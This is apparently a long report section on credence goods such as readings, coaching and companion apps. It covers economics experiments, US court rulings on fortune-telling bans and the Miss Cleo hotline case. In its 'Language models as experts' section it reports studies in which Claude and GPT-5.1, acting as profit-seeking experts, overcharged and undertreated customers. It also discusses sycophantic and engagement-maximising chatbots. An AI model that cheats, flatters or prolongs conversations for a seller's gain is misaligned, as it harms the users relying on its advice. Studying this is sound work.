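Customers in the experiment knew only their own history. Public ratings may work better, and Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved outcomes for computer repair customers. Those customers could at least tell whether their computer worked. Buyers of a personality reading have no similar way to check it, so a five-star review is good evidence that the reviewer enjoyed the reading but not that it was accurate.

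Competition also produced poor results. With no other rules, letting customers choose among four experts cut the average price paid from 7.08 to 5.35, but the market achieved only 13% of the possible gains. Customers chose the cheapest expert and often got the wrong treatment.

A second opinion helps only if the next expert is more honest than the first. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a theoretical market in which every expert overcharges and nobody seeks a second opinion, because customers expect the next expert to lie too. If customers and experts have different expectations of one another, the same market can settle at a lower level of fraud, where some customers do seek second opinions and the risk of losing them restrains the experts.

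### Separating advice from sale, and licensing

Darby and Karni suggested separating diagnosis from treatment. A doctor who earns nothing from selling drugs has less reason to prescribe too many, which is one argument for keeping pharmacies separate. In a laboratory experiment where participants played physicians, separation cut overtreatment by 26% but raised undertreatment by 19%. The overall gain was about 5% and could have been due to chance. Separation also wastes effort when diagnosis is much of the work, as in car repair, where a mechanic has to open the engine to find the fault.

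*Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) proposes a way to pay experts when only the customer knows whether a treatment worked. One expert diagnoses and another treats. If the customer reports that a cheap treatment failed, the first expert is paid less and the second is paid more, which gives the first a reason to diagnose correctly. The customer pays the same total either way, so they cannot save money by lying. The arrangement fails if the two experts secretly share the money or if the customer cannot recognise failure.

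Unlike all of these, licensing controls who may sell and leaves the sale itself largely unchanged. Little evidence supports it. Dentists and taxi drivers need official permission to work, and the audits found many dishonest ones, but didn't compare them with unlicensed rivals. Training doesn't reliably produce honesty either. In one experiment, medical students showed more concern for patients than other students did. In another, professional car mechanics were more inclined than other participants to sell unnecessary services, perhaps because of habits learned at work.

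A licence provides a public record and gives the seller something to lose. An undercover audit of licensed dentists could in principle end careers, but an unlicensed life coach who loses one business can start another under a new name.

### Language models as experts

A company that replaces human advisers with a language model can no longer rely on whatever honesty those advisers had. Erlei tested the consequences with the same costs and values as the 2011 experiment, in a single round in which four experts competed for four customers. People played the experts in some markets. In others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, played them on behalf of a person who kept the earnings. Claude's instructions were to care only about maximising those earnings. The customers were people in the United States, playing for real money.

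With no rules, Claude gave every customer the cheap treatment and charged the higher price, whereas only about 30% of human experts planned to cheat at least one customer. The customers seem to have expected something like this, since 66% approached a human expert and between 44% and 50% approached Claude, depending on what past market data it had received. Four customers together earned 7.4 points from human experts and at most 3.6 from Claude, compared with the 6.4 they would have earned if none had approached an expert.

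Liability removed the difference in trust, with 77% to 78% of customers approaching each kind of expert. The markets were also equally efficient. But in two of the three versions, Claude's prices shifted much of the benefit to the seller. Customers earned 7.6 points as a group, compared with 10.1 with human experts, and the sellers earned more than twice as much as human experts did.

When Erlei gave Claude 300 records of trades between people, Claude copied a common human pricing pattern under verifiability, charging 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. The expert earns the same profit either way at those prices, so customers could reasonably take them as a sign of honesty. 67% of customers came, and Claude undertreated them even though it gained nothing by doing so. This result bears directly on checkable claims because the prices were visible, yet customers who read them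 as they would a person's prices drew the wrong conclusion.

The experiment is better evidence of what a seller can get from a model than of whether a chatbot on someone's phone will cheat them. Claude was playing a game with neutral labels such as "Player A", under orders to make money and stay in character. It also cheated in simulated markets when it had no stated objective, but a model that advises a real person may behave differently. A company that pays human advisers by commission will still employ some who refuse to cheat, but a compliant model given the same incentive may cheat in every conversation.

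Erlei also let human experts delegate decisions to Claude and choose its objective, and most of those who had the option did so. Some told it to maximise their own earnings, and others told it to maximise the total earnings of both sides. When customers could not see the objective, 53% picked an expert whose model maximised only the expert's earnings, probably because it set lower prices. When the objective was visible, that share fell to 11%, and the share picking an expert whose model maximised total earnings rose from 20% to 58%. With no other rules, the market achieved 74% of its potential income when customers could see the objective, compared with 52% when they could not.

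That is a better result than visible treatments have produced. Disclosure may have worked because the experimenters guaranteed that the statement was true and that the model followed it. A company can advertise that its coach "puts your goals first" while tuning it to increase renewals. Only the company's instructions, training data and product tests would show whether the claim is true.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had language models play the customers as well as the experts. They used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, to run 600 single-round markets and a further set of 16-round markets. In single-round markets with no rules, the customers almost always stayed away unless the experts had instructions to maximise everyone's total earnings.

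Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all customers entered the market, but experts without instructions to consider the customer kept undertreating almost all of them. Customers watched the prices but paid little attention to the incentives those prices gave the expert. Reputation had inconsistent effects. When experts were instructed to serve themselves, four customers together earned $55 if they could recognise individual experts and $160 if they could not. They would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market for all 16 rounds. When experts had no stated objective, customers were better off if they could recognise individual experts.

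No person lost money in these simulations, and they are weak evidence of how people choose a companion or a coach. They are more relevant to whether a personal shopping agent can protect a buyer from a seller's agent. GPT-5.1 did not do so reliably, at least without better instructions.

### Remedies for a reading

A seller cannot be held liable for a reading such as "You have strength you have never used", because nobody can prove that it failed. Liability is hard to enforce even in medicine. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ask how anyone could prove to a court that a patient is or isn't in pain. The patient at least knows whether the pain is there, while the buyer of a reading has no comparable way to know whether it is accurate. People also readily accept vague descriptions as accurate portraits of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect, so a seller could safely offer a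 refund to anyone who found the reading inaccurate.

Verification protects buyers of astrological readings better than the laboratory results suggest. Customers in the experiment could see what the expert had done but still did not know whether they had needed it. Someone who pays for a reading by a human astrologer, or one calculated from their own birth chart, wants that process for its own sake, just as some shoppers want dolphin-friendly tuna. Proof of the process shows that they got what they paid for. This gives regulators an economic reason to pursue claims about authorship and method without taking a position on astrology.

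Drugov and Troya-Martinez (2018), in *Vague lies and lax standards of proof*, model a seller who can bias advice and also make it less precise, and an authority that may fine the seller for misleading buyers. In their model, advice becomes both more biased and less precise when the authority needs stronger proof or when more buyers are credulous. If this applies to apps, a demanding standard of proof would push sellers further towards predictions too vague to disprove.

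Separating diagnosis from treatment is well suited to stopping an old abuse, in which a psychic claims to find a curse and then charges to remove it, as prosecutors alleged Tiffany Evans did on Long Island. The psychic is in the same position as a mechanic who both finds a fault and charges to repair it. A rule against selling remedies for supernatural problems the seller has diagnosed would remove much of the profit in finding them. The rule would also cover an app that warned of a bad month and offered a paid protection ritual.

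A licence for readers would be hard to justify as a test of skill, because examiners could test knowledge of the tradition but not whether it works. Registration could still give customers a name and address for complaints.

### Remedies for a coach

Coaching fits the original model much better. Suppose a user tells Lantern, the imaginary app, that they can't sleep. The cause might be late-night scrolling or depression. Lantern undertreats if it offers bedtime tips to someone who needs a doctor, and overtreats if it sells a six-month programme to someone who only needs to keep their phone out of the bedroom.

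Liability can work when the parties agree on an observable goal, such as saving £1,000 by June or finishing a ten-kilometre race, but not when the goal is to "become more confident". Even a measurable goal depends partly on the customer, who might stop running and then demand a refund. A company could limit refunds to people who completed the programme, but this requires records that both sides accept. The company might also steer customers towards goals they would have reached anyway, so a regulator should check how similar people fared without the app.

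Bester and Dahm propose that a company could tie payment to the customer's own report when no one else can confirm the result. A monthly subscription already does this crudely, because a dissatisfied customer can cancel. The proposal depends on the customer having no use for more treatment once the problem is solved, but coaching customers may enjoy extra sessions and falsely report failure to get them. The opposite error is probably more common, because a customer who likes being agreed with may report success when nothing has improved. This rewards the company for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

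How a seller earns money deserves as much attention as how it measures success. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that physicians paid for each service tend to provide too much, while those paid a fixed sum per patient tend to provide too little. A company that charges for its AI coach by the session has a reason to prolong the programme. A flat fee weakens that reason but also rewards the company for using a cheaper, worse model. Commissions are a more obvious danger, given the record of the Indian insurance agents, and a company whose coach recommends supplements or courses should not earn a share of the sales.

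Licensing is easiest to defend for services that border on therapy, where undertreatment can do serious harm and professional standards exist. Several states have begun to draft rules for these services. The case for licensing help with a budget or a training plan is weak, and requiring human credentials could remove a cheap service that works. Claims about who designed the programme and what happened to earlier customers can still be checked in the ordinary way.

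### Remedies for a companion

The comfort an AI companion provides is largely an experience good, meaning that buyers can judge it by using it. Users are the best judges of whether a conversation made them feel calmer. Free trials, reviews and easy cancellation can put pressure on companies that sell dull or unpleasant companions, so a rule requiring proof of comfort would not protect anyone.

Users are poor judges of how a companion app affects their lives over a year, because they cannot compare that year with one without the app. As with a reading, it is therefore hard to hold the seller liable to an individual unless the harm is specific enough to trace. A regulator can still require a proper study to support a claim about the average user, such as "reduces loneliness", and the mixed findings so far are a good reason to do so.

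Overtreatment in this market would mean more hours of company than the user would choose on reflection. Taxi fares suggest a partial remedy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that the fixed part of a fare gives a driver a reason to take many passengers instead of driving each one the long way round. A companion app that sells messages, gifts or minutes has no fixed charge. With a flat monthly fee, the operator earns nothing directly from another hour of chat, though it may still seek longer conversations if attached users are more likely to renew.

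Verification of an AI companion should also cover what the company built it to do. Customers in Erlei's study changed their choices sharply once they knew what an expert's model was trying to maximise. Users might also choose differently if they knew that a company had selected the current version of a companion because people found it harder to end conversations with it. Such a disclosure would need an outside check, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite research in which disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest made the advice more biased and customers less likely to reject it.

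Experience is also a weaker guide to software than to wine. A drinker who liked one bottle can expect another of the same vintage to taste much the same, but a company can change an AI companion overnight for every user, after they have told it their secrets and paid for the year.

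## Free speech and the fall of the bans, 1985 to 2026

The First Amendment may prevent American lawmakers from adopting the remedy that works best in an economic model, because readings, coaching and chat all consist of words. For most of the history of the fortune-telling bans, judges did not think the amendment limited such bans much. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Ohio Supreme Court rejected a free-speech defence in 1928, saying that liberty of speech "is not license to speak anything that one pleases". The Arkansas Supreme Court held in 1961 that lawmakers were entitled to believe that nobody can foretell the future, and could therefore ban the trade altogether. Judges often called fortune-telling inherently deceptive, so prosecutors did not have to prove that a particular reader had lied.

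That shortcut became harder to defend as the US Supreme Court strengthened free-speech protections. In 1976 the Court held that even advertising has some constitutional protection. It also came to presume that laws restricting speech because of its subject or message are invalid. Such laws usually face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires them to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

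### Azusa and the sincere fortune-teller

Later courts often cited the Supreme Court of California's *Spiritual Psychic Science Church v. City of Azusa* (1985). Azusa, a city near Los Angeles, banned people from practising astrology, palmistry, hypnotism, magic, prophecy and many other arts for a fee. Fatima Stevens, a minister of the church, had assured the city attorney that the church would use its business licence only for religious workshops and counselling. In 1979 she advertised fortune-telling in a local newspaper. The church lost its licence, and in 1981 the church and Stevens sued. The Los Angeles Times' *Gypsy Fortune Telling Argued in High Court* quoted the city's attorney defending the ban as protection against "a worthless service, a deceptive practice".

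The city first argued that it was regulating a business. The judges answered that Stevens's business was conveying thoughts and opinions, and that speech keeps its protection when the speaker makes a profit. The city then argued that paid readings were commercial speech, which gets less protection. The court defined commercial speech as speech whose only purpose is to advance a transaction, such as an advertisement for cherries at a dollar a box. Stevens's readings did not fit this definition because they were the product being sold. If payment alone made speech commercial, a lecture on Marxism would get less protection if the organisers charged for tickets.

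Finally, the city argued that fortune-telling was inherently deceptive. The court conceded that many fortune-tellers commit fraud, since those who do not believe their predictions are lying about their own beliefs. But a sincere fortune-teller is giving an opinion, however dubious, as are economists who forecast interest rates and pollsters who forecast elections.

The ordinance failed two tests. It was overbroad because it prohibited protected speech along with fraud, and its wording could have covered Bible lessons and hypnosis by a psychotherapist. It also restricted more than necessary, even if treated as a regulation of conduct that affected speech only incidentally, because California already had a narrower law, section 332 of its penal code, which punishes as thieves people who fraudulently obtain money by "pretensions to fortunetelling."

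The decision relied on California's constitution, so it did not bind other states. All seven judges agreed that the ordinance was too broad, but two thought a valid ordinance was possible, and Justice Malcolm Lucas would have upheld a narrower ban.

### Offering a fortune and telling one

Lincoln, Nebraska, went further than Azusa and banned the business of telling people about their past or future, along with advertising it. In *Argello v. City of Lincoln* (1998), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit applied the First Amendment itself. It held that the ordinance restricted speech because of its content, so the city needed a compelling interest, and it had none. "Citizens are at liberty to believe that the earth is flat," the court wrote. The city also could not defend the ordinance as a law against fraud, because it applied even to fortune tellers who believed what they said.

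The judges also adopted the lower court's view that an offer such as "I'll tell your fortune for twenty dollars" is commercial speech, but that the fortune itself, such as "I see in your future," is not, because it is what the client has paid for.

Regulators therefore have a constitutional reason, as well as a practical one, to concentrate on the claims used to sell a reading. If Lantern, the imaginary app, advertises astrologers with 20 years' practice, that is an offer, and the First Amendment does not protect it if it is misleading. A state can then act against the advertisement without proving that anyone meant to deceive. A prediction such as "A turning point in love is close" is the fortune itself and has much stronger protection.

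An app can mix a prediction with a sales pitch more easily than a palm-reader with a price list can. Suppose Lantern's adviser tells a user that a difficult month is coming and that a $12 report explains how to survive it. The Supreme Court of California noted that a person who uses words to sell worthless land has no free-speech defence, because the words only serve the sale. A prosecutor could compare Lantern's warning to that sales talk, while Lantern's lawyers would say that it was part of the reading.

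### Maryland's ban on payment

An ordinance in Montgomery County, Maryland, let people tell fortunes but punished them for demanding or accepting payment. Nick Nefedro, who ran fortune-telling businesses elsewhere and wanted to open one in the county, challenged the ordinance in *Nefedro v. Montgomery County* (2010), decided by the Court of Appeals of Maryland. The county argued that it was regulating payment, not speech. The court disagreed, relying partly on a 1991 US Supreme Court decision against a New York law that took away criminals' earnings from books about their crimes. People speak less when they cannot earn money from speaking, so banning payment for one kind of speech burdens that speech.

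The court applied strict scrutiny. Both sides agreed that preventing fraud was a compelling interest, but the county already had an ordinance against deceptive trade practices, and Maryland had its own fraud laws. The court also refused to defer to the county's view that fortune-telling is inherently deceptive, because a legislature could then ban any speech by declaring it deceptive.

Judge Glenn Harrell, the only dissenter, thought the majority was naive about the trade. Some lawyers and journalists lie while others work honestly, but Harrell thought nobody could sell genuine predictions. He quoted a federal judge who had upheld nearly identical Maryland bans in 2002 and had observed that the law does not allow the sale of "a bogus cancer remedy" just because the seller believes in it.

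The comparison holds for a fortune teller who claims to cure an illness or remove a curse that is ruining a business, because customers may give up real treatment or large sums of money. It is weaker for vague praise, such as telling customers they have untapped strength, because no trial could disprove that in the way a trial can show that a cancer remedy fails. A customer who wanted an hour of comfort may also have received it.

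### Psychic Sophie and professional speech

Governments did better in court when they regulated fortune-tellers without banning them. Patricia Moore-King worked as "Psychic Sophie" in Chesterfield County, Virginia, in an office building she shared with clinical psychologists. The county classed her as a fortune-teller, a term that included anyone who "claims or pretends to disclose mental faculties of individuals" for pay. Fortune-tellers needed a permit from the police chief, who took their fingerprints and checked their backgrounds. They also had to pay a $300 licence tax and could work only in certain zones. Moore-King refused to pay the tax and sued in 2009.

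In *Moore-King v. County of Chesterfield* (2013), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected the argument that predictions are inherently deceptive, because accepting it would also remove protection from religious prophecy, financial forecasts and medical diagnosis. The court added that false speech does not automatically lose protection. In 2012 the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down a law against lying about military medals, and its lead opinion stressed that in fraud and defamation cases the speaker must generally know a statement is false or be reckless about its truth.

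Moore-King still lost, because the court applied the professional-speech doctrine, which gave the state more power over people who give personal advice in private to paying clients than over people who address the public. The idea came from a 1945 opinion by Robert Jackson, one of the dissenters in *Ballard*, who wrote that a state may forbid someone to practise law without a licence but may not stop the same person from making a speech about rights. Since Moore-King advised individual clients for money, the county could require a permit and a tax, much as governments license doctors and taxi drivers. The judges thought extra rules were reasonable because no equivalent of a medical board supervises fortune-tellers.

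Her religious claim failed too, because the court considered her beliefs a way of life rather than a religion. She had written that she did not follow a particular religion and would "pretty much go with my inner flow".

*Moore-King* would have been a convenient precedent for regulating AI coaches, which also give personal advice in private for money. Chesterfield's definition was broader than the New York law in *Pellman*, which did not cover character readers. Lantern claims that its personality reading discloses the user's mental faculties, so a county with the same definition could at least have argued that the company needed a permit.

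### The Supreme Court rejects the separate category

The professional-speech doctrine lasted only a few more years. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the US Supreme Court considered a California law that required certain pregnancy centres to post notices about state-funded abortions. California argued it could regulate the centres' professional speech more freely than ordinary speech. The Court said it had never recognised professional speech as a separate category, and listed *Moore-King* among the appeals-court decisions that had done so.

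*NIFLA* left states two ways to regulate professionals' speech without facing strict scrutiny. They could require sellers to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech. They could also regulate professional conduct in ways that affected speech only incidentally, as when a surgeon must explain the risks before operating. Many states hoped the second exception covered talk therapy.

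The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, largely ended that hope. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, on minors. Kaley Chiles, one such counsellor who only talks with clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. The justices held, eight to one, that it restricted her speech based on viewpoint, because it let her help a client accept a gay identity but not help one who wanted to change it.

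Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that calling speech a treatment does not turn it into conduct, because "the First Amendment is no word game". A law restricts speech incidentally if the speech is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, or if the law would apply whatever the speaker's message was. For example, a ban on outdoor fires also stops people from burning flags. Colorado's law met neither condition. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a stricter test, and SCOTUSblog reported that the Court had strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

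Colorado had also admitted that unlicensed life coaches could lawfully give the advice it forbade Chiles to give. The law would never have applied to an unlicensed company with an AI coach.

### Kagan, Jackson and the patient who cannot judge

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote that a law restricting a subject without favouring an opinion "would raise a different and more difficult question". An example might be a rule that stopped counsellors from giving clients any investment advice. Kagan suggested that such rules might not need strict scrutiny in health care, where the risk of censorship may be small.

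Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented because she thought few useful medical rules could be neutral in that way. A state that forbids a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less, for example, rightly takes a side. She argued that Colorado was regulating medical treatment and that the effect on speech was incidental. She added that patients cannot work out for themselves, from medical debate, which treatment is best.

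That is the credence-good problem from the economic literature. Gorsuch's answer was to trust the marketplace of ideas to discover truth, but a public debate that takes 20 years to correct an error does little for a patient who follows bad advice this year. His better argument was about who sets the standard. American psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, so under Jackson's approach a state could have punished counsellors in the 1950s for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

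Jackson warned that speech-only therapy might become "effectively unregulatable". The majority opinion does not go that far. It says that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, and distinguishes these from control over a professional's opinions. It also distinguishes malpractice suits, in which patients must prove that a breach of professional duty injured them. This requirement protects unpopular advice that harms nobody. Rules that let a licensing board discipline a counsellor purely for what was said in a session, without proof of injury, are more doubtful.

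The rules Jackson considered at risk include Kansas bans on guaranteeing a cure and on claims of professional superiority that a counsellor "cannot substantiate". These bans look safer than Jackson feared, because they concern promises about the service, and courts have long allowed states to punish false promises made to win customers.

*Chiles* also makes the old fortune-telling bans harder to defend. In 1915 a judge explained New York's ban by citing the legislature's disbelief in prophecy, and that disbelief could now be evidence that the state favored one viewpoint. Chesterfield's special tax would be hard to defend for a similar reason, since the county charged it only to people who said certain kinds of things.

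### The Pennsylvania tarot case

*Rios v. Martin* shows how far the states have retreated. Beck Rios, the tarot reader whom Hanover's police chief warned in October 2023, sued the chief and the borough over Pennsylvania's 1861 ban. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined the case to defend the law. The state argued that the law is constitutional because it covers only fraudulent fortune-telling, and did not claim that all fortune-telling is fraud.

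The dispute therefore depended on the meaning of "pretends", since the law applies to a person who "pretends for gain or lucre, to tell fortunes". In the August 2025 opinion on Counsel Stack, Judge Jennifer Wilson consulted dictionaries from 1851 to 1884 and found that "pretend" could mean to deceive, to make believe, or to put in a claim "truly or falsely". She concluded that the text covered honest fortune-tellers and performers too. Pennsylvania's old decisions did not narrow it. In 1935, a court upheld the conviction of a fortune-teller who had charged a sick woman $32 to remove a spell supposedly cast by her sweetheart's mother, but it did not say that every conviction required fraud.

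Wilson let Rios continue to challenge the law as a whole on two grounds, that it violated the First Amendment and that it was too vague. She dismissed the claims about how Hanover had treated Rios, because a town is generally not liable under federal civil-rights law for merely enforcing a state statute. Rios was free to amend those claims. Officials could still try to prove that they had consistently used the law only against fraud. So far they had cited three prosecutions, one from 1999 and two from 2015.

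In July, Tabb (2026) reported in *Pennsylvania Tarot Reading Lawsuit Advances After Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss* that the judge had rejected the state's latest attempt to end the case. The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional. A conference on 22 July was to set a timetable for exchanging evidence.

### What a state can still do

Under these decisions, a state may punish a proven lie told for money, but can rarely ban a whole category of advice for being false. The table applies that rule to Lantern, assuming that courts treat a chatbot's output as speech.

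| What the state does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Prosecutes Lantern for knowingly selling readings by an invented astrologer | Lawful. The First Amendment does not protect fraud. |
| Fines Lantern for advertising "Reduces anxiety in two weeks" after studies show no effect | Lawful. The claim is misleading advertising, and the state need not prove intent. |
| Requires the sales page to say that software writes the readings | Probably lawful, as a factual disclosure in commercial speech. |
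| Taxes only companies that sell personality readings | Doubtful. The tax depends on what the company's product says. |
| Forbids the adviser to encourage divorce but lets it encourage reconciliation | Almost certainly unlawful, because the rule favours one opinion. |
| Bans paid predictions | Almost certainly unlawful, because fraud laws are a narrower remedy. |

A false statement inside the reading is harder to punish than one in the advertisement. Prosecutors would normally have to show that someone at the company knew it was false or was reckless about its truth.

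### The customers whom fraud law misses

Lucas made the best case for the bans in *Azusa*. He argued that many customers are old or ill and live on fixed incomes, that victims are often too embarrassed to complain, and that prosecutors struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a reader meant to deceive. Fraud law also applies only after the money is gone, and Lucas wrote that it would be little comfort to "an Azusa widow bilked of her life savings" by a fortune-teller who had already left town.

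The economic evidence strengthens this argument. Fraud law depends on victims noticing that something went wrong, and buyers of a credence good may never notice. It also doesn't protect a widow from a fortune-teller who sincerely believes in the readings but takes as much of her money as a fraudulent one would.

The Supreme Court of California replied that convenience cannot justify banning honest speech along with fraud. The Court of Appeals of Maryland gave the same answer when Montgomery County argued that a ban was more efficient than prosecuting fraud afterwards. That answer is persuasive as a matter of principle, but it does not help the widow.

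In practice, police enforced the bans too rarely to protect anyone reliably. Ordinary theft law also covers many of the worst losses, such as those of Sylvia Mitchell's clients, so repealing the bans removes little protection for those victims.

States can still protect the customer of a sincere but expensive psychic with rules that don't depend on what the psychic says, such as a right to cancel, a clear running total of charges, or a limit on how much any seller can bill by phone or app without fresh consent. Such rules are safest if they apply to every seller of a similar service. A spending limit that applied only to psychics would invite the kind of free speech challenge that Nefedro won.

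## Psychic hotlines and the rules on paying by the minute, 1992 to 2002

In 1992 the US Congress adopted price rules for telephone lines that charged callers extra by the call or by the minute. The rules applied regardless of what the seller told callers, whether the line sold job listings or tarot readings. Psychic hotlines are the closest precedent for an app that profits from keeping its users talking, because a hotline earned more the longer a caller stayed on the line, whatever the psychic said.

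### How a 900-number call worked

Callers reached these lines by dialing numbers that began with 900. The seller's system recorded the caller's number and the length of the call, and the charge appeared on the caller's ordinary telephone bill. Callers did not have to give a card number or sign anything, and they usually owed the money as soon as the call ended. The Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act 1992, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, cites this immediate debt as a reason the advertisements had to be accurate.

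The Act required the FTC to write detailed rules, and the Pay-Per-Call Rule took effect in November 1993. According to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Pursuant to the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act* (1998), a television or print advertisement must show the price next to the phone number, in characters at least half the size of the number. Each call must open with a free recorded message that names the company, describes the service and states the price. A caller who hangs up within three seconds of the tone that ends the message pays nothing. Sellers may not use a toll-free number to connect people to a paid line.

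Customers have 60 days from the bill to dispute a charge, and they can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. The company that sent the bill must correct or explain it within two billing cycles, and nobody may threaten the customer's credit record in the meantime. A company that breaks these rules forfeits up to $50 of the disputed charge.

The FTC staff guide *Complying with the 900-Number Rule* (2013) explains that customers can report a billing error if the price was higher than advertised or the seller misrepresented the service, but not if they are merely dissatisfied with its quality. A caller who never got a reading can therefore dispute the charge under the Rule, while a caller who thought the reading was useless cannot dispute it on that ground alone.

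The FTC's Rule also has a gap that suited psychics. If a seller knows in advance how long a programme lasts, the advertisement must state the maximum charge, which for a ten-minute recording at $2.95 a minute is $29.50. Live conversations are exempt because nobody knows how long they will last, so callers to a psychic line could learn the price per minute but not the likely cost of a reading. Congress had asked the FTC to consider requiring automatic disconnection at the end of a programme and warning beeps during live group calls, but the Rule requires neither.

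### Miss Cleo's free readings

Miss Cleo, a television psychic played by Youree Dell Harris, advertised a hotline run by Access Resource Services and Psychic Readers Network, two companies in Fort Lauderdale, Florida. In long commercials, she used tarot cards to answer callers' questions, usually in less than three or four minutes each, and viewers saw a toll-free number to call for a free reading.

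The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2002), filed that February, describes what happened to people who called. They first heard of the 900 number and its price, typically $4.99 a minute after a few free minutes, when an operator or a recording gave them the number. The readers who answered it were contract workers in a national network. They usually began by asking for the caller's name, birth date, postal address and email address, then read them back for confirmation. In many cases this used up all the free minutes before the reading began.

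The companies paid readers a bonus for each new address. They then sent those people messages in which a "psychic" claimed to have urgent information about their love life, money or career and invited them to call for another free reading.

*Who Could Have Foretold a Bad Psychic Experience?* (Los Angeles Times, 2002) describes a call that an Associated Press reporter made to the line in April 2002, two months after the FTC sued. The operator promised five free minutes, but the recorded message promised three. The reporter ended the call after seven minutes and four seconds, while the psychic reader was still suggesting new questions. The company billed $29.94 for a nine-minute call with three minutes free. If it had rounded the call up to eight minutes and honoured the operator's promise, the charge would have been $14.97.

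### How long people stayed on the line

Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that nearly 6 million people had called Miss Cleo's hotline and that the average call cost more than $60, according to AccessWDUN's *Uncle Sam vs. Miss Cleo*. Callers got three free minutes and then paid $4.99 a minute, so the average call lasted about 15 minutes, four to five times as long as Miss Cleo's readings on television.

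Repeat calls, as well as long ones, seem to have contributed to the charges. ConsumerAffairs' *Miss Cleo Settles for $500 Million* reported that the companies billed about $1 billion over three years and collected about half of it. At $60 a call, $1 billion is nearly 17 million calls, or almost three per caller. These figures are rounded and may not cover quite the same period.

According to the FTC, the companies paid readers by the minute and tracked each reader's "call average", the mean number of minutes the reader kept callers on the line. The companies often required an average of at least 12 or 15 minutes, which is about the call length implied by the $60 charge, and could dismiss readers who fell short. A computer offered each new call first to the readers with the highest averages.

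That routing system would have lengthened the average call even if no reader had changed their behaviour. Suppose one reader averages 10 minutes per call and another averages 20. The company sells 1,500 minutes if they split 100 calls equally, but 1,800 if the slower reader gets 80 of them. The routing was an early form of engagement optimisation, the practice of designing or training a product to increase how long, how often or how intensely people use it. A company that tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the longest conversations does much the same thing.

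The readers also had scripts or written guidelines that made readings longer. The FTC alleged that they repeated information slowly, gave vague answers and avoided ending the reading. Some told callers that their free minutes had not run out, or that they would get a credit for the extra time. A vague reading is easy to prolong because it has no natural end, and the caller cannot tell how many cards a question requires.

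Former readers describe similar targets. In Refinery29's *What It Was Like Working For A Billion-Dollar Sham*, one who worked for the network in 2001 recalled having to average at least 24 minutes per call. Liberty Forrest's *The Truth About Working on a Psychic Phone Line* describes a required monthly average of 35 minutes. Readers who fell below it lost their higher rate of pay and eventually their jobs. These are personal recollections and the targets differ, but both match the complaint's account of how the system worked.

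The Refinery29 writer found the target easy to meet because most callers were lonely and wanted to talk. Her last caller was an elderly woman in financial trouble who believed she was exchanging personal emails with Miss Cleo, one of which had told her to call that day. The writer kept her on the line for well over 24 minutes, then resigned. Conversation was probably a large part of what such callers were buying, at a very high price, so it is hard to say how much of a long call was padding.

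### What the regulators charged

The FTC's complaint contained six counts.

| Count | Allegation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Advertisements promised free readings that callers often did not get. |
| 2 | Readers and other agents lied about what a call was costing. |
| 3 | The companies demanded money that people did not owe, including for calls from lines they had disconnected. |
| 4 | The companies kept making sales calls and gave people no reasonable way to stop them. |
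| 5 | Advertisements hid, omitted or contradicted the price. |
| 6 | The companies threatened people's credit records before investigating their disputes. |

None of these counts depended on whether the readings were true or the readers were psychic. The advertisements often carried an entertainment disclaimer in small print, but it was no defense to any of the six counts, because selling a reading as entertainment does not excuse misstating its price.

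The FTC's complaint also described how viewers saw Miss Cleo in the advertisements but reached someone else when they called, yet none of its six counts alleged that the advertisements misled people about who would answer. The complaint described prolonged calls too, but no count treated prolonging a call as unlawful in itself. A hotline that advertised its price honestly and then stretched every call to an hour would probably not have been liable under any of the counts.

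The FTC could have argued that such a practice was unfair, but it would have had to show that callers could not reasonably avoid the harm, and a caller can hang up. Count 4, the only count based on unfairness, did not have that problem because people could not stop the sales calls. A regulator that objects to a chatbot's long conversations would face the same objection, so it would need evidence that the design makes it unreasonable to expect users to stop.

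Customers also noticed the price. More than 2,000 people had complained to the FTC, and the companies' lawyer dismissed them as a handful among millions of satisfied callers. A low complaint rate proves little about a product whose quality buyers cannot judge. Customers could, however, check their telephone bills, and about half of what the companies had billed remained unpaid. Some of the people billed had never made the calls.

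The companies settled in November 2002. They agreed to stop selling pay-per-call services, forgive an estimated $500 million in customer charges, return uncashed checks and pay the FTC $5 million. They did not admit guilt, but acknowledged that the FTC had a "good-faith basis" for its charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Psychic Hotline Settles Fraud Charges*. The order was worth most to people who had refused to pay, because the $5 million was about 1% of what the companies had probably collected from everyone else.

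Several states brought their own cases. In Missouri the two companies and two of their officers pleaded guilty to unlawful merchandising practices in October 2002. Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties, records that they had to cancel about $18.8 million in bills but pay only $56,000 in restitution and a $20,000 fine.

Florida instead sued Harris herself and challenged her to prove that she was a renowned shaman from Jamaica. Much of that claim could be checked. A birth record could show where she came from, and Reuters reported that she was born in Los Angeles. Investigators could also find out whether anyone had heard of her before the commercials. Whether she was a shaman is harder to check, because no public register lists shamans, and if the title is a religious one, *Ballard* prevents a jury from deciding whether the beliefs behind it are true.

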